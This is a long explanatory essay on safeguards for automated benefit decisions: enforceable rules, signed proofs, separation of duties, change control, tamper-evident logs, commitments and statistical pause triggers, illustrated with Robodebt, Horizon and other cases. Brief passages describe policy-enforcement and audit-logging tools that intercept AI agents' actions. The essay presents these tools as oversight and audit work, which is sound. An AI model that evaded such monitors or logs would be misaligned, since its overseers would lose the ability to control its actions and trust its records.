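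Software can detect when a rule such as "every appeal is decided within 30 days" is broken, but to prevent the breach it would have to stop time from passing or write the decision itself. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. In one example, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until that time has passed. In another, every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, which no monitor of this kind can enforce. Similarly, a monitor can enforce a notice period by blocking the action until the period ends, but it can't enforce an appeal deadline.

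Some monitors can also cause actions. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) expresses parts of European data protection law in a logic that includes time, and labels each event by whether the monitor can observe, suppress or cause it. If the software can cause a payment, an agency can replace the unenforceable promise about appeals with the rule "if the appeal is undecided after 30 days, payment resumes". The table applies the same reasoning to other rules.

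| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension without prior notice | Yes | It can refuse the stop order |
| No suspension until 14 days after notice | Yes | It can refuse until the date arrives |
| At most 100 suspensions a week | Yes | It can count, and refuse the next one |
| Every appeal is decided | No | The decision could always come later |
| Every appeal is decided within 30 days | No | It can neither hold back the date nor decide the appeal |
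| If an appeal is undecided after 30 days, payment resumes | Yes | The software can restart the payment |
| Nationality makes no difference to the result | No | One case doesn't show how the program would have treated someone else |

A monitor can't enforce the last rule in the table either, but for a different reason. Schneider shows that a monitor watching one run of a program can't determine whether one piece of information influenced another, because that depends on what would have happened in other runs. An agency can enforce a stricter rule by withholding the nationality field from the program, although a surname or address may reveal much the same information.

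A simple way to make payments resume without a timer that somebody has to maintain is to have every stop order expire. The weekly payment run checks for a current stop order and pays if there is none. The rule becomes "never withhold money without a current order", which is a safety property. No gate can guarantee that the payment run takes place, but if it fails, every claimant goes unpaid and the agency finds out at once.

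Legislatures have used the same idea for decisions on paper. Since November 2014, a request to a French public authority has generally counted as accepted if the authority does not reply within two months. Most requests for money are exempt, so the rule does little for people waiting for a benefit.

### A suspension process with a gate

The man with the bakery wages receives a payment of 200 a week, which the law ends if he earns more than 800 in a month. On 1 March the tax office reports wages of 900. The agency would have to take his case through the following states before it could withhold anything.

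| State | Is he paid? | Next state | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Yes | Flagged | A wage record disagrees with his case file |
| Flagged | Yes | Verified | An official confirms the earnings with a source other than the wage file and signs the finding |
| Verified | Yes | Notified | The notice office delivers a letter stating the finding and signs the delivery date |
| Notified | Yes | Reviewed | Another official considers his replies and any exception in the law, and signs the result |
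| Reviewed | Yes | Suspended | 14 days have passed since delivery, and the payment system accepts a stop order |
| Suspended | No | Paying | The stop order expires after 30 days |

An official needs only one signature to return the case to "Paying" from any other state. Restoring a payment should be easier than stopping it, because the man could lose his home if the agency wrongly suspends his payment, while a wrong restoration only costs the agency some money.

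The signatures are digital. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If somebody changes one digit of the document, the check fails. The caseworkers' software can therefore pass the proofs along but can't write them. The payment system then runs a check like this one:

```
accept_stop(order, case, today):
    V, N, R = order.verification, order.notice, order.review

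    refuse unless all of these hold:
        V, N and R have valid signatures
        their signers are three different people
        V.finding = N.finding = R.finding = case.finding
        V.source is not the source that raised the flag
        today is at least 14 days after N.delivery_date
        R.replies = case.replies
        R.result = "suspend"
        any appeal in the case has a signed decision
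        the rule's legal approval covers the section now in force
        this order has not been used before

    case.stopped_until = today + 30 days

weekly_payment(case, today):
    if case.stopped_until is later than today: withhold
    otherwise: pay
```

To keep the payment stopped for longer than 30 days, the agency has to submit a new order that passes every line again. If the man has appealed in the meantime, his appeal must be decided before the new order can pass.

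In one version of his case, he earned all 900 in February, and in the other, half of that money was for January.

| Date | He earned 900 in February | He earned 450 in February |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The tax office's file raises the flag | The same |
| 4 March | The bakery confirms 900 for work in February, and an official signs that finding | The bakery confirms that it paid him 900 in February, and an official signs the same finding |
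| 5 March | The notice office delivers the letter | The same |
| 12 March | He replies that he earned the money but needs it for rent | No reply |
| 20 March | The reviewer finds that no exception applies and signs | The reviewer sees no reply and signs |
| 21 March, morning | Nothing new | The post room scans a payslip that he sent |
| 21 March, afternoon | The stop order passes every line, and the payment stops until 20 April | The list of replies has changed since the review, so the payment system refuses the order and keeps paying |
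| 22 March | He can appeal | The reviewer reads the payslip, corrects the finding to 450 and closes the case |

The order in the second case failed because a check had gone out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* examines this problem with a passport application. An app confirms that a draft is ready, and the applicant then edits a field. The recorded result is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. The prototype software therefore repeats its checks immediately before acting and issues a permission that works only once.

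Its tests used only a few artificial cases. A partial check, which looked at permissions and at whether the records matched the outputs of the services that produced them, let through four of five invalid requests. The full check blocked all five and accepted all three valid requests. With 304 recorded events, the check typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Storage and networks would add delays in a real payment system, but the main burden of a gate is the time people spend producing the proofs.

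### Choosing the safe default

If a proof is missing, a signature doesn't match or the register of laws is offline, the man in this example keeps getting paid. The underlying principle is that a system should refuse an action unless something permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

The principle doesn't specify which action needs permission. An agency worried about fraud could require permission to pay, so that claimants received money only while every record was in order. Every computer failure would then stop their payments. When someone already lives on a benefit, stopping the payments should be the action that needs permission.

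If a gate blocks the refusal of a new application, the applicant still has no money and waits longer. *AllotNet*'s rule has the same weakness, because it lets the software make a household queue but not reject it. A safe default for new applicants would have to be a provisional payment once a deadline passes. That is a much bigger commitment, because the agency has never established that these people qualify.

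Continuing to pay can hurt recipients too. If the man turns out to have earned too much, the agency may ask him to repay what he received in the extra weeks. A legislature that wants a safe default should also decide whether people must repay money they received only because the agency was slow.

A default can also be too strict. A payment system that refused every order to suspend payments, even after notice had been given, would still comply with "no suspension without prior notice". Schneider points out that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one in this sense. The agency should therefore test the system with orders it should accept as well as orders it should refuse.

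### The gate works only from records

Suppose the man's payslip reached the agency on 19 March but sat in a tray until the 25th. The records would look the same as if he had sent nothing, so the list of replies would match and the gate would accept the stop order.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* proves a general result about such cases. A guard is sound if it never accepts an action that fails the required tests. Let w be any situation that could be the real one, obs(w) what the records would show in that situation, and A(w) the statement that the action would then pass the tests. The most permissive sound guard follows this rule:

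accept the records o only if A(w) is true for every possible w with obs(w) = o

If two situations look the same in the records but call for opposite decisions, the guard has to refuse in both. More analysis won't help because the records don't contain the difference, so the agency has to add a record that does. Here it could be a daily signed statement from the post room that it has scanned everything received by a certain date. The gate would then refuse any stop order until that date was later than the end of the notice period.

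By the same reasoning, when the software refuses to act, the message it shows the official can only give a reason that holds in every situation consistent with the records. It can say "a reply arrived after the review" but not "he still qualifies", because the payslip might concern a different job.

Choosing the smallest set of records that separates all the acceptable cases from the unacceptable ones is a hard computational problem in general, but six possible sources give only 64 combinations, so an agency could try them all. Listing the situations that might arise is the difficult part. If the agency forgets that people can be paid for two months at once, the calculation will still produce an answer, but it will be wrong.

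Software for controlling AI agents depends on similar conditions. The software described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) is guaranteed to block every action that violates a policy, as long as all actions pass through it and its observations are accurate.

### A signature is not proof of thought

For the most part, a gate shows only that somebody ticked a box, not that anyone did the check. It can even make skipped checks harder to find. When the check is optional, a manager can look for files without a tick, but once the software requires the tick, every file has one, including those that nobody looked at.

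Designers can make it harder to produce the proof without doing the check. A confirmation directly from the employer's payroll system is better evidence than a typed note about a phone call, and a delivery receipt from the postal service is better than the date on a letter. The software can hide the wage figure from the reviewer, require the reviewer to enter the earnings shown in the evidence, and compare the two numbers. It can also reject verification that relies on the same tax file that triggered the flag, as the pseudocode does. Robodebt's averages would have failed that condition because the department had only the tax office's figures.

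These measures work for facts but are much less effective for judgements, such as whether cancelling a payment is appropriate for this person. The gate can require a written reason, but it can't detect whether the reviewer thought about that reason or just pasted it in. Careful review depends on the workload, evidence and authority that the agency gives the reviewer. The gate can only ensure that the reviewer has the file before the payment stops.

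### Separation of duties

The pseudocode requires three different signers so that no one person can carry out every step, a principle accountants had used for centuries. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military systems focused on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. In one of their examples, a company buying goods should pay only after different people have authorised the order, recorded the delivery and recorded the invoice.

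In Clark and Wilson's model, staff can change important data only through approved programs, called well-formed transactions, that keep the data consistent. The system also records which person may use which program on which data. Someone who certifies a program as correct may not use it, so the developer who approves the benefits agency's stop-order software could not submit stop orders.

An agency can separate duties permanently or case by case. In a branch with four officials, a permanent split might make two verifiers and two reviewers, and no case can be completed if both reviewers are ill. Under a case-by-case rule, often called dynamic separation of duty, anyone may do either job but not both on the same case, so any two officials can complete one. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, gave a commercial example of a dynamic rule that the US military's standard mechanisms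 could not implement on their own. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed both the military criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules. Formal models are useful for designing a gate, but a control can work without matching one exactly.

Clark and Wilson recognised that separation of duties fails if people collude, and suggested choosing the people at random so that a dishonest pair could not count on getting the same file. In a benefits office, a more likely problem is that two officials who sit together and trust each other may sign whatever the other has signed out of habit. Random assignment, preferably across branches, helps with this too. Someone outside the branch should also issue the signing keys, because anyone who can create keys can invent a second official.

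Separating checks adds little when everyone shares the same mistake. DEWR and Services Australia each had their own checks, but both agencies believed that the law still allowed automatic cancellation, so requiring a third signature from an official who believed the same thing would not have changed the outcome.

### Emergency bypasses

Agencies sometimes need to stop payments immediately, for instance when criminals have redirected thousands of them to their own bank accounts. Fourteen days' notice would be absurd in that case. But once a quick route exists, agencies tend to use it for ordinary cases too.

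If the ordinary process takes three weeks and the emergency route takes an hour, even honest staff at a branch with a backlog will be tempted to call more cases urgent. Once half the stop orders go through as emergencies, reviewers can't pick out the abuses, and many people lose the protection of the notice requirement.

A benefits agency can limit the damage by building the emergency route into the gate instead of around it. The gate could require signatures from two officials outside the branch for an emergency stop, send the person a letter at the same moment, and end the stop after seven days. It could also accept at most twenty such orders a week. For redirected payments, the agency could limit the emergency order to holding back payments to the new account, so that the real claimant gets paid into the old one.

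The weekly limit of twenty orders will sometimes be too low. If criminals redirect 3,000 payments in one night, a senior official will need the power to raise the limit for a few days. That official might raise it too readily, but would have to do so under their own name and state how long the increase lasts. Frequent emergencies may also mean that the ordinary process is too slow, in which case the agency should change that process openly instead of relying on exceptions.

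### Tying code to the statute

One condition in the pseudocode checks that a lawyer has approved the rule for the version of the law in force. For each rule in the program, the agency must store the section of the statute that the rule implements and the version of that section for which a lawyer approved the rule. When an amendment to that section takes effect, the approved version no longer matches the one in force, so the gate blocks stop orders under that rule. Other cases continue as usual.

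In the Australian job-seeker program, software that refused to act until a check was done would have halted cancellations on 8 April 2022, when an amendment changed "must" to "may". The halt alone would not have solved the problem, because the policy team believed that the amendment changed nothing, and the lawyers might have approved the old program for the new section within five minutes.

The approval therefore has to include test cases written from the new text. A lawyer could have based one on the explanatory memorandum's example of a person who turns up late for an appointment. In that case, the official rejects the excuse but decides that cancellation isn't appropriate, so the payment continues. The old program would have failed this test because it had no way to record that decision. A test like this is far more likely to expose the mistake than having someone state on a form whether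 the software complies with the law.

Writing legal rules as code can help with this work. In 2021, Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language in which the code for each legal provision sits beside its text so that lawyers and programmers can read them together. When they used it to write the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official software.

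But if the code contains a misreading of a section, the program applies it to everyone until somebody corrects it, whereas an official who misreads the section harms only the people in that official's files.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, say that automated features should never replace the criteria set by law. If the legal test for a treatment is "medical necessity", a program may consider certain factors, but nobody should presume that these are the only way to show necessity. The person affected must be able to raise other factors with whoever reviews the decision.

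A gate can follow this rule by stopping a payment only when the coded test is met and a reviewer has decided to suspend. The reviewer can then refuse a suspension if the code is too harsh. If the code is too lenient, the agency keeps paying some people it shouldn't, which gives it a strong reason to find the error. With Australia's aged care tool, by contrast, the program's result bound the assessor even when it was too low.

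Linking code to statutes creates practical problems. Parliaments constantly amend sections, often only to renumber a cross-reference, and officials who have approved fifty harmless changes may approve the next one without reading it. The meaning of a section can also depend on a definition in another Act, so the register has to list those definitions too. Court rulings are the hardest case because they can change what a statute means without changing its text. When the Dutch Council of State changed its reading of the childcare law in 2019, a program that compared versions of the statute would have found no difference. Somebody has to enter important rulings in the register by hand, and like any other stated safeguard, that job is easy to neglect unless a named person is responsible for it.

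### Changing the gate itself

A programmer could delete the notice condition in a few seconds, so the gate's reliability depends on how changes to it are controlled. At HMRC, a single workshop moved the payroll check to the end of the process without needing senior approval.

Change control applies the separation of duties to software changes. An agency could require three people to sign every new version of the gate: the developer who wrote the change, a lawyer responsible for the legal requirements, and someone outside the program with no savings target. The payment system would compute a hash of the new version, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and run that version only if all three people had signed the same hash. If a developer edited the live program after approval, the hash would change and the payment system would keep running the approved version.

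Changes that weaken the safeguards should need stricter approval than changes that strengthen them. Adding a condition or lengthening the notice period can at worst delay some stops, so one signature and a quick test may be enough. Removing a condition should need all three signatures and a waiting period of perhaps two weeks, during which the agency tells its ombudsman. A gate can enforce a waiting period well.

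Before any release, the software should also run a fixed set of test orders that it has to refuse:

- an order without a verification
- an order on which the same person signed twice
- an order submitted 13 days after notice
- an order whose review predates the latest reply
- an order that has already been used

If the new version accepts any of them, the release stops. Anyone who wants to remove the notice requirement then also has to delete a test called "refuse after 13 days", which is hard to pass off as a minor technical update. Landau and colleagues recommend repeating realistic tests after every significant change and keeping old versions so that the agency can reproduce a challenged decision. The agency also needs a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, or the signatures will be of little use later.

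A contractor that runs the payment system may be able to replace the gate without asking anyone. Landau and colleagues want governments to use procurement contracts to secure people's ability to challenge decisions, and to stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct those challenges. For a gate, the contract should give the agency the source code, let it hold the signing keys and forbid the supplier to install a version without the agency's signatures. If an agency signs a ten-year contract without these terms, adding them later may cost more than the gate.

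None of this can stop a department from removing the gate if all its leaders want it gone. A minister can tell the three signers to approve the removal, or replace them with people who will, and that may be lawful unless a statute requires the check. The software can only require several people to sign the change and prevent it from happening by accident in a workshop.

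## What must be recorded, and how can the record be trusted and used?

A court can also use the signed proofs that let a stop order through the gate to establish, months later, what the agency did. Australia's employment department struggled to compensate job seekers partly because its files often held too little information to show what they had lost. A decision record is the stored account of one decision. The agency has to choose what each record will contain before the first case arrives, because nobody can recover unrecorded facts later.

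### The fields of a decision record

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, consider much research on accountability for automated decisions too narrow because it focuses on explaining how a model reached its result. They start from English administrative law, under which agencies have no general duty to give reasons and judges seldom consider whether an outcome was right. Judges ask whether the proper official made the decision, on relevant and accurate facts, without bias. If the agency has recorded each step of the process, a court can answer most of these questions without understanding how the program works internally. They call a process recorded this way "reviewable". They write mainly about machine learning, but the approach also suits systems that follow fixed rules.

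The table shows what a reviewable record might contain for the man with the bakery wages, assuming he earned all 900 in February.

| Field | Entry in his case | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input and source | Wages of 900, tax office file of 1 March | Whether the agency had the right facts |
| Verification | The bakery confirmed the wages on 4 March; official's name | Whether a second source supported them |
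| Rule and version | Section of the Act, date of its text, program version | Whether the program applied the law in force |
| Program's result | Over the limit by 100, before any official changed anything | How far the official relied on the program |
| Notice | Full text of the letter, delivered 5 March | Whether he knew what to answer |
| His replies | Letter of 12 March about his rent | Whether the reviewer had all the evidence |
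| Review | Reviewer's name, options on the screen, choice, reasons, time | Whether a person with power to refuse considered the case |
| Exceptions | Error messages, retries, overrides | Whether the case took an unusual route |
| Effect | 200 a week withheld from 21 March | What he lost, and from when |
| Afterwards | Any appeal, correction or repayment | Whether the agency put a mistake right |

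Cobbe and colleagues want the record to show what actually happened, because manuals and specifications often describe something else. A clerk in a Polish job centre who disliked a profile could go back and enter different answers. The record has to keep the earlier answers too, or it would look as though the clerk had agreed with the program's profile from the start.

Other facts concern the system as a whole, such as why the agency bought it, who assessed the risks, what tests it passed and who approved each change. The agency can store these once and link each decision record to the version in use that day. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because staff never think anyone will need an account of such choices. Services Australia, for example, could not produce a record of how it had satisfied itself about the 2022 amendment.

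The claimant needs the facts and reasons in plain language, the court needs the complete record of one case, and the auditor needs the same few fields from thousands of cases. Recording everything would not meet these needs, because an auditor may learn less from forty million lines of server messages than from two well-chosen pages.

### Records that leave a rule undecidable

An agency can log every event in its payment system and still be unable to prove that it carried out a check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for software agents that use language models to send emails, query databases and make payments on someone's behalf. An auditor who compares a log with a rule may find that the system complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log lacks a field needed to decide.

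Suppose no payment may stop until a reviewer approves it, and the payment system keeps this log:

```
time             event          case   weekly amount
21 March 14:05   stop payment   4417   200
21 March 14:05   stop payment   4418   200
21 March 14:06   stop payment   4419   185
```

Reviewers approved the stops in cases 4417 and 4419, but nobody looked at case 4418. The log would contain the same three lines if reviewers had approved all of them or none, so no auditor can tell from it what happened. Another million lines of this kind would not help. Two more columns would:

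```
case   approved by   approved at
4417   official 31   20 March 10:09
4418   none          -
4419   official 12   20 March 16:40
```

The program should write "none" instead of leaving the space empty, because an empty space could also mean that a reviewer approved the stop and the software failed to save it. Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell a step that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that systems may have to log the start and end of each phase.

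They also prove that an auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if every field the rule depends on is recorded somewhere in the relevant steps. They admit that this is "not a deep result", but an agency can use it before launch by listing its rules next to the fields it records. With the three-line log, an auditor could check whether the agency kept to a limit of 100 stops a week, because the log has the date of every stop. The auditor could not check the other four rules: whether notice arrived 14 days earlier, whether a second source confirmed the wages, whether different people signed, and whether the review came after the last reply.

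The method covers only rules that a program could check. No column can settle whether a reviewer seriously considered a person's hardship.

When a rule is undecidable, one side has to bear the doubt. DEWR left it with the job seekers by asking them for more evidence, which few supplied. A statute could put it on the agency instead by treating an unrecorded check as not done. Some sound decisions would then be overturned because officials did the check but forgot to record it, but the agency, unlike the claimant, can prevent this because it designs the log.

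### Hashes and hash chains

An agency facing a lawsuit may be tempted to change its records to help its case, and in an ordinary database an administrator can often do so without leaving a trace. Accidents can also damage records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software fault at the courts service of England and Wales that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost.

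Engineers detect such changes with hashes, the short codes that the gate also uses to recognise approved software. A common method, SHA-256, turns a document of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different documents with the same hash.

Storing a separate hash for each record is not enough, because someone could delete a record together with its hash. A hash chain ties each record to the ones before it. Here H stands for the hash calculation:

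```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)
...
```

If someone alters record 2, h2 changes. The program calculates h3 from h2, so h3 and every later hash change too. Anyone who kept a copy of the last hash can recalculate the chain and see that the new last hash doesn't match their copy.

Without such a copy, the chain offers little protection against the agency itself. Its staff could alter record 2, recalculate the later hashes in seconds and show a court a flawless chain. Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures above hash chains because outsiders can verify a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. But an agency that rewrites its log can sign the new version with its own key, so somebody outside the agency has to hold the latest hash.

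### Merkle trees and published roots

Checking one record against the end of a long chain can require data about every later record. A claimant whose decision was followed by a million others would need data about all of them. In 1979 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised a more economical structure, now called a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With four records it looks like this:

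```
a  = H(record 1)     b = H(record 2)
c  = H(record 3)     d = H(record 4)

ab = H(a, b)         cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)
```

Suppose the man's record is number 3. To prove that the tree includes it, the agency gives him the record and the hashes d and ab. He calculates c from the record, then cd from c and d, and then the root from ab and cd. If his result equals the root that the agency published earlier, his record was in the tree in exactly this form. He can check this without seeing anybody else's file.

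Each further level of the tree doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, records, so proving that any one of them is included takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

Suppose the agency prints the root in the official gazette every evening. In September the claimant in case 4418 sues, and a manager inserts an approval dated 20 March into the record. The altered record has a new hash, which changes every hash above it, up to the root. The new root doesn't match the one printed in the March gazette, and the manager can't take back every printed copy.

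The agency could try to start a new tree that leaves out an embarrassing record. To prevent this, each new tree must contain the previous one, and a similarly short proof can show that it does. Public logs of website certificates have worked this way since 2013.

Even if the agency publishes each day's root, it can alter that day's records before publication, and the root won't show that a decision was never logged. Receipts help with both problems. If every letter about an adverse decision carries the hash of its record, the recipient can later demand proof that the record is in the tree. An agency that can't supply the proof has either changed the record or left it out.

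### Writing the record before the effect

An agency could sign ten years of old database entries tonight, but as Nian and colleagues explain, the signature would give no assurance about changes made before then.

The order of events also matters within a single decision. If the payment system stops a payment before writing the record, a crash between the two steps leaves the recipient without money and without any record of why. If it writes the record first, a crash leaves a record of a stop that never happened, but the recipient still gets paid. Database designers call writing the record first write-ahead logging. The agency can enforce this order by having the payment system reject any stop order until the log returns a signed receipt for a complete record. A missing field then holds up the decision on the day it is made, when the official can still fill it in honestly, instead of being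 discovered in court three years later.

Early reasons are also better evidence. An official who writes reasons after an appeal arrives already knows which objection they have to meet.

Checking and recording each action takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers, which intercepts an agent's action, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 actions, it added a median delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second, which would be negligible in a weekly payment run. Aegis was less successful at tracing responsibility. It recorded which component carried out an action, but not always the whole chain of people and programs behind it. A benefits log has the same weakness if it attributes every stop to "overnight batch", so it should also name the official who released the batch.

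### Committing to a rule in advance

Claimants may also want proof that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. This is hard to prove when the agency has a good reason to keep the rule secret, as a tax authority does when it selects returns for audit. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) propose a way to prove it without revealing the rule.

Their method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency could, for example, combine a document with a long random number, called the opening key, and publish the hash of the two together. Nobody can read the document from the hash, and the agency can't later substitute another document. The random number stops people from guessing short records. Without it, a neighbour could hash every possible weekly payment from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

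The procedure has four steps:

1. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes A, a commitment to the program that contains the rule.
2. For each case it publishes B, a commitment to the person's data, and C, a commitment to the result.
3. It also publishes a proof that the program in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

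Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common classroom example, a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and her friend claims that they differ. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who was bluffing would guess right half the time, but the chance of doing so twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, but she doesn't know which one is red. Proofs about computer programs use much harder mathematics, but they also make a successful bluff extremely unlikely.

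The timing of step 1 also prevents a corrupt tax authority from picking a person it dislikes and then writing an audit rule to select that person. If the authority must publish the commitment well before the tax returns arrive, it can't tailor the rule to those returns.

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the US lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The lottery for the 2012 visas at first gave wrong results because of programming errors. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating all the random numbers from one starting value, the seed, which would combine a secret number the agency had committed to in advance with numbers it didn't control. Officials then couldn't try one seed after another until their favourites won.

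The proofs can also help test whether nationality affected a result, which a gate can't do. The program can run each case twice, once with the nationality changed, and the agency can prove, without disclosing the file, that both runs gave the same answer. It would have been useful to require this test for the Dutch tax authority's risk score, although it wouldn't detect a program that inferred nationality from a surname.

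The method guarantees procedural regularity, which is Kroll and colleagues' term for consistency with a rule fixed in advance. They are clear that the rule may still be bad policy. Robodebt could have met this standard fully, because its program averaged people's income by the same formula every time. The rules for stopping a benefit should normally be public anyway, so secrecy there is justified mainly for personal data and for choosing whom to investigate.

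An agency might also destroy the opening key. Everyone would then know that it had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. A court could presume that the hidden information was unfavorable to the agency, as American federal judges may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A log that nobody has altered can still contain false data. The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches, over shortfalls shown by its accounting software, Horizon. The software was faulty, and hashing its records would have preserved the false balances. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, and an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

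The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The government announced a review of these cases in February 2025. The review still has no independent reviewer, according to a motion of 26 November 2026, UK Parliament's *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026).

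The law made Horizon evidence hard to challenge. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) gives the history. Under a 1984 Act, prosecutors who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working correctly.

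The organisation that runs the software usually has the evidence of a fault. A subpostmaster could see that the branch's figures made no sense, but not that other branches had the same problem. The High Court found in 2019 that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

Reform has been slow. In 2022 a minister said in a written answer that the government had "no plans to review the presumption" (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). The government asked for evidence on the subject between January and April 2025, but the presumption was still in force in March 2026, when members of the House of Lords discussed a plan to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron calls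 the plan a "quick fix" and asks how people can show that software was wrong without proper access to it. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

The government reasonably worries that a duty to certify every device could clog the courts, because computer evidence now appears in huge numbers of cases, including routine driving offences. Its 2025 paper therefore proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This would help a claimant accused of fraud after a data match, but not someone disputing a benefit debt outside the criminal courts, so one of the peers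 asked the minister to look at the civil rules too.

A benefits agency can already attach to each decision record a list of the known faults in that version of the software, and name the person or program behind every entry. It can also show the claimant the entries before stopping the payment, while the claimant's employer still remembers the work.

### Reasoning that the form leaves out

A record can be accurate in every field and still mislead if the software had no field for something important. This can happen with eCAT, the program American disability examiners use to write up their decisions. Tech Policy Press reports that the Social Security Administration reconfigured version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer base a decision on rule 204.00, although the regulation had not changed. The agency wanted to stop examiners from using the rule by accident, and it may have been right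 to do so. But the change affected every case, and the only sign of it in a file would be that an argument was missing.

The US immigration enforcement agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make about people in detention. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

A decision record can expose such changes if it stores all the options on the official's screen as well as the one the official chose. An auditor can then compare the options with the statute and see when one disappeared. The screen should also have a free-text box for unlisted reasons, which feeds into the official explanation. Officials in a hurry will mostly leave it empty, but a sudden rise in its use would be a good sign that the menu is missing an option.

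### Privacy and retention

The record of the bakery case contains the man's wages, his employer and his trouble with the rent. Other claimants' records would include diagnoses or a violent partner's name. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could do serious harm if they leaked, especially to vulnerable people, and could attract police interest. They recommend strict access controls and a log of who opened which record, when and why.

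As introduced, Britain's recent data protection reform bill would have ended the duty of police to log why they were accessing personal data, according to Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*. A dishonest officer would probably not enter the real reason, but the log is still useful because an investigator can check the reason given.

Removing a record from a tamper-evident log's hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual way to allow deletion is to put only commitments in the log and keep the records themselves in ordinary storage. When a record is due for deletion, the agency erases both it and its opening key. The log can still be verified, but nobody can recover the man's wages from the hash that remains. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar but more elaborate system, in which officials can't back-date records and must account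 for deleting them.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. The EU's AI Act requires agencies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, yet Australian job seekers needed evidence about events three years earlier. Keeping data too long is also dangerous. Under Robodebt, the department kept tax data that it should have destroyed and used it to pursue people over old payments. An agency could reasonably keep the record of an adverse decision until every route of appeal has closed, and delete a person's matched data within weeks if it never flagged them. The law could also allow it to use old decision records to correct or defend a decision, but not to look for new debts.

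### Using the records to pause a system

Decision records can also reveal that a whole system has started to go wrong. Suppose an agency normally reverses 5% of its suspensions. Some batches will have more reversals than others purely by chance, and the standard error measures how large these chance differences typically are. For a normal rate p and a batch of n decisions, the formula is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

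With p = 0.05 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0109, or 1.09 percentage points. Three standard errors above the normal rate is 5% + 3 × 1.09%, or about 8.3%. The agency would expect 20 reversals in the batch, and 34 or more would exceed the 8.3% threshold. The payment system could then block further stop orders of that kind until someone outside the program has looked into the cause and signed a restart.

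If nothing is wrong, about one batch in 500 will cross the line by chance. An agency that completes ten batches a week would have roughly one false alarm a year, which seems tolerable. If the true rate of reversals doubled to 10%, a batch of 400 would trigger the pause about 86% of the time. A batch of 100 fills up sooner, but its line is 11.5%, so it would trigger the pause only about 30% of the time at the same reversal rate.

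A rule like this might have helped the British families whose child benefit stopped. In HMRC's pilot, the payroll check cleared 12.6% of the matches, so the alarm threshold for a batch of 400 would have been about 17.6%. In the rollout, the check eventually cleared 22%, so the first 400 matches would very probably have set off the alarm while HMRC was still opening only a few hundred enquiries a week. This comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it should, because the later check was simpler and more favourable to claimants. HMRC would also have had to run the check on those early matches, but it had moved the check to the end of the enquiry.

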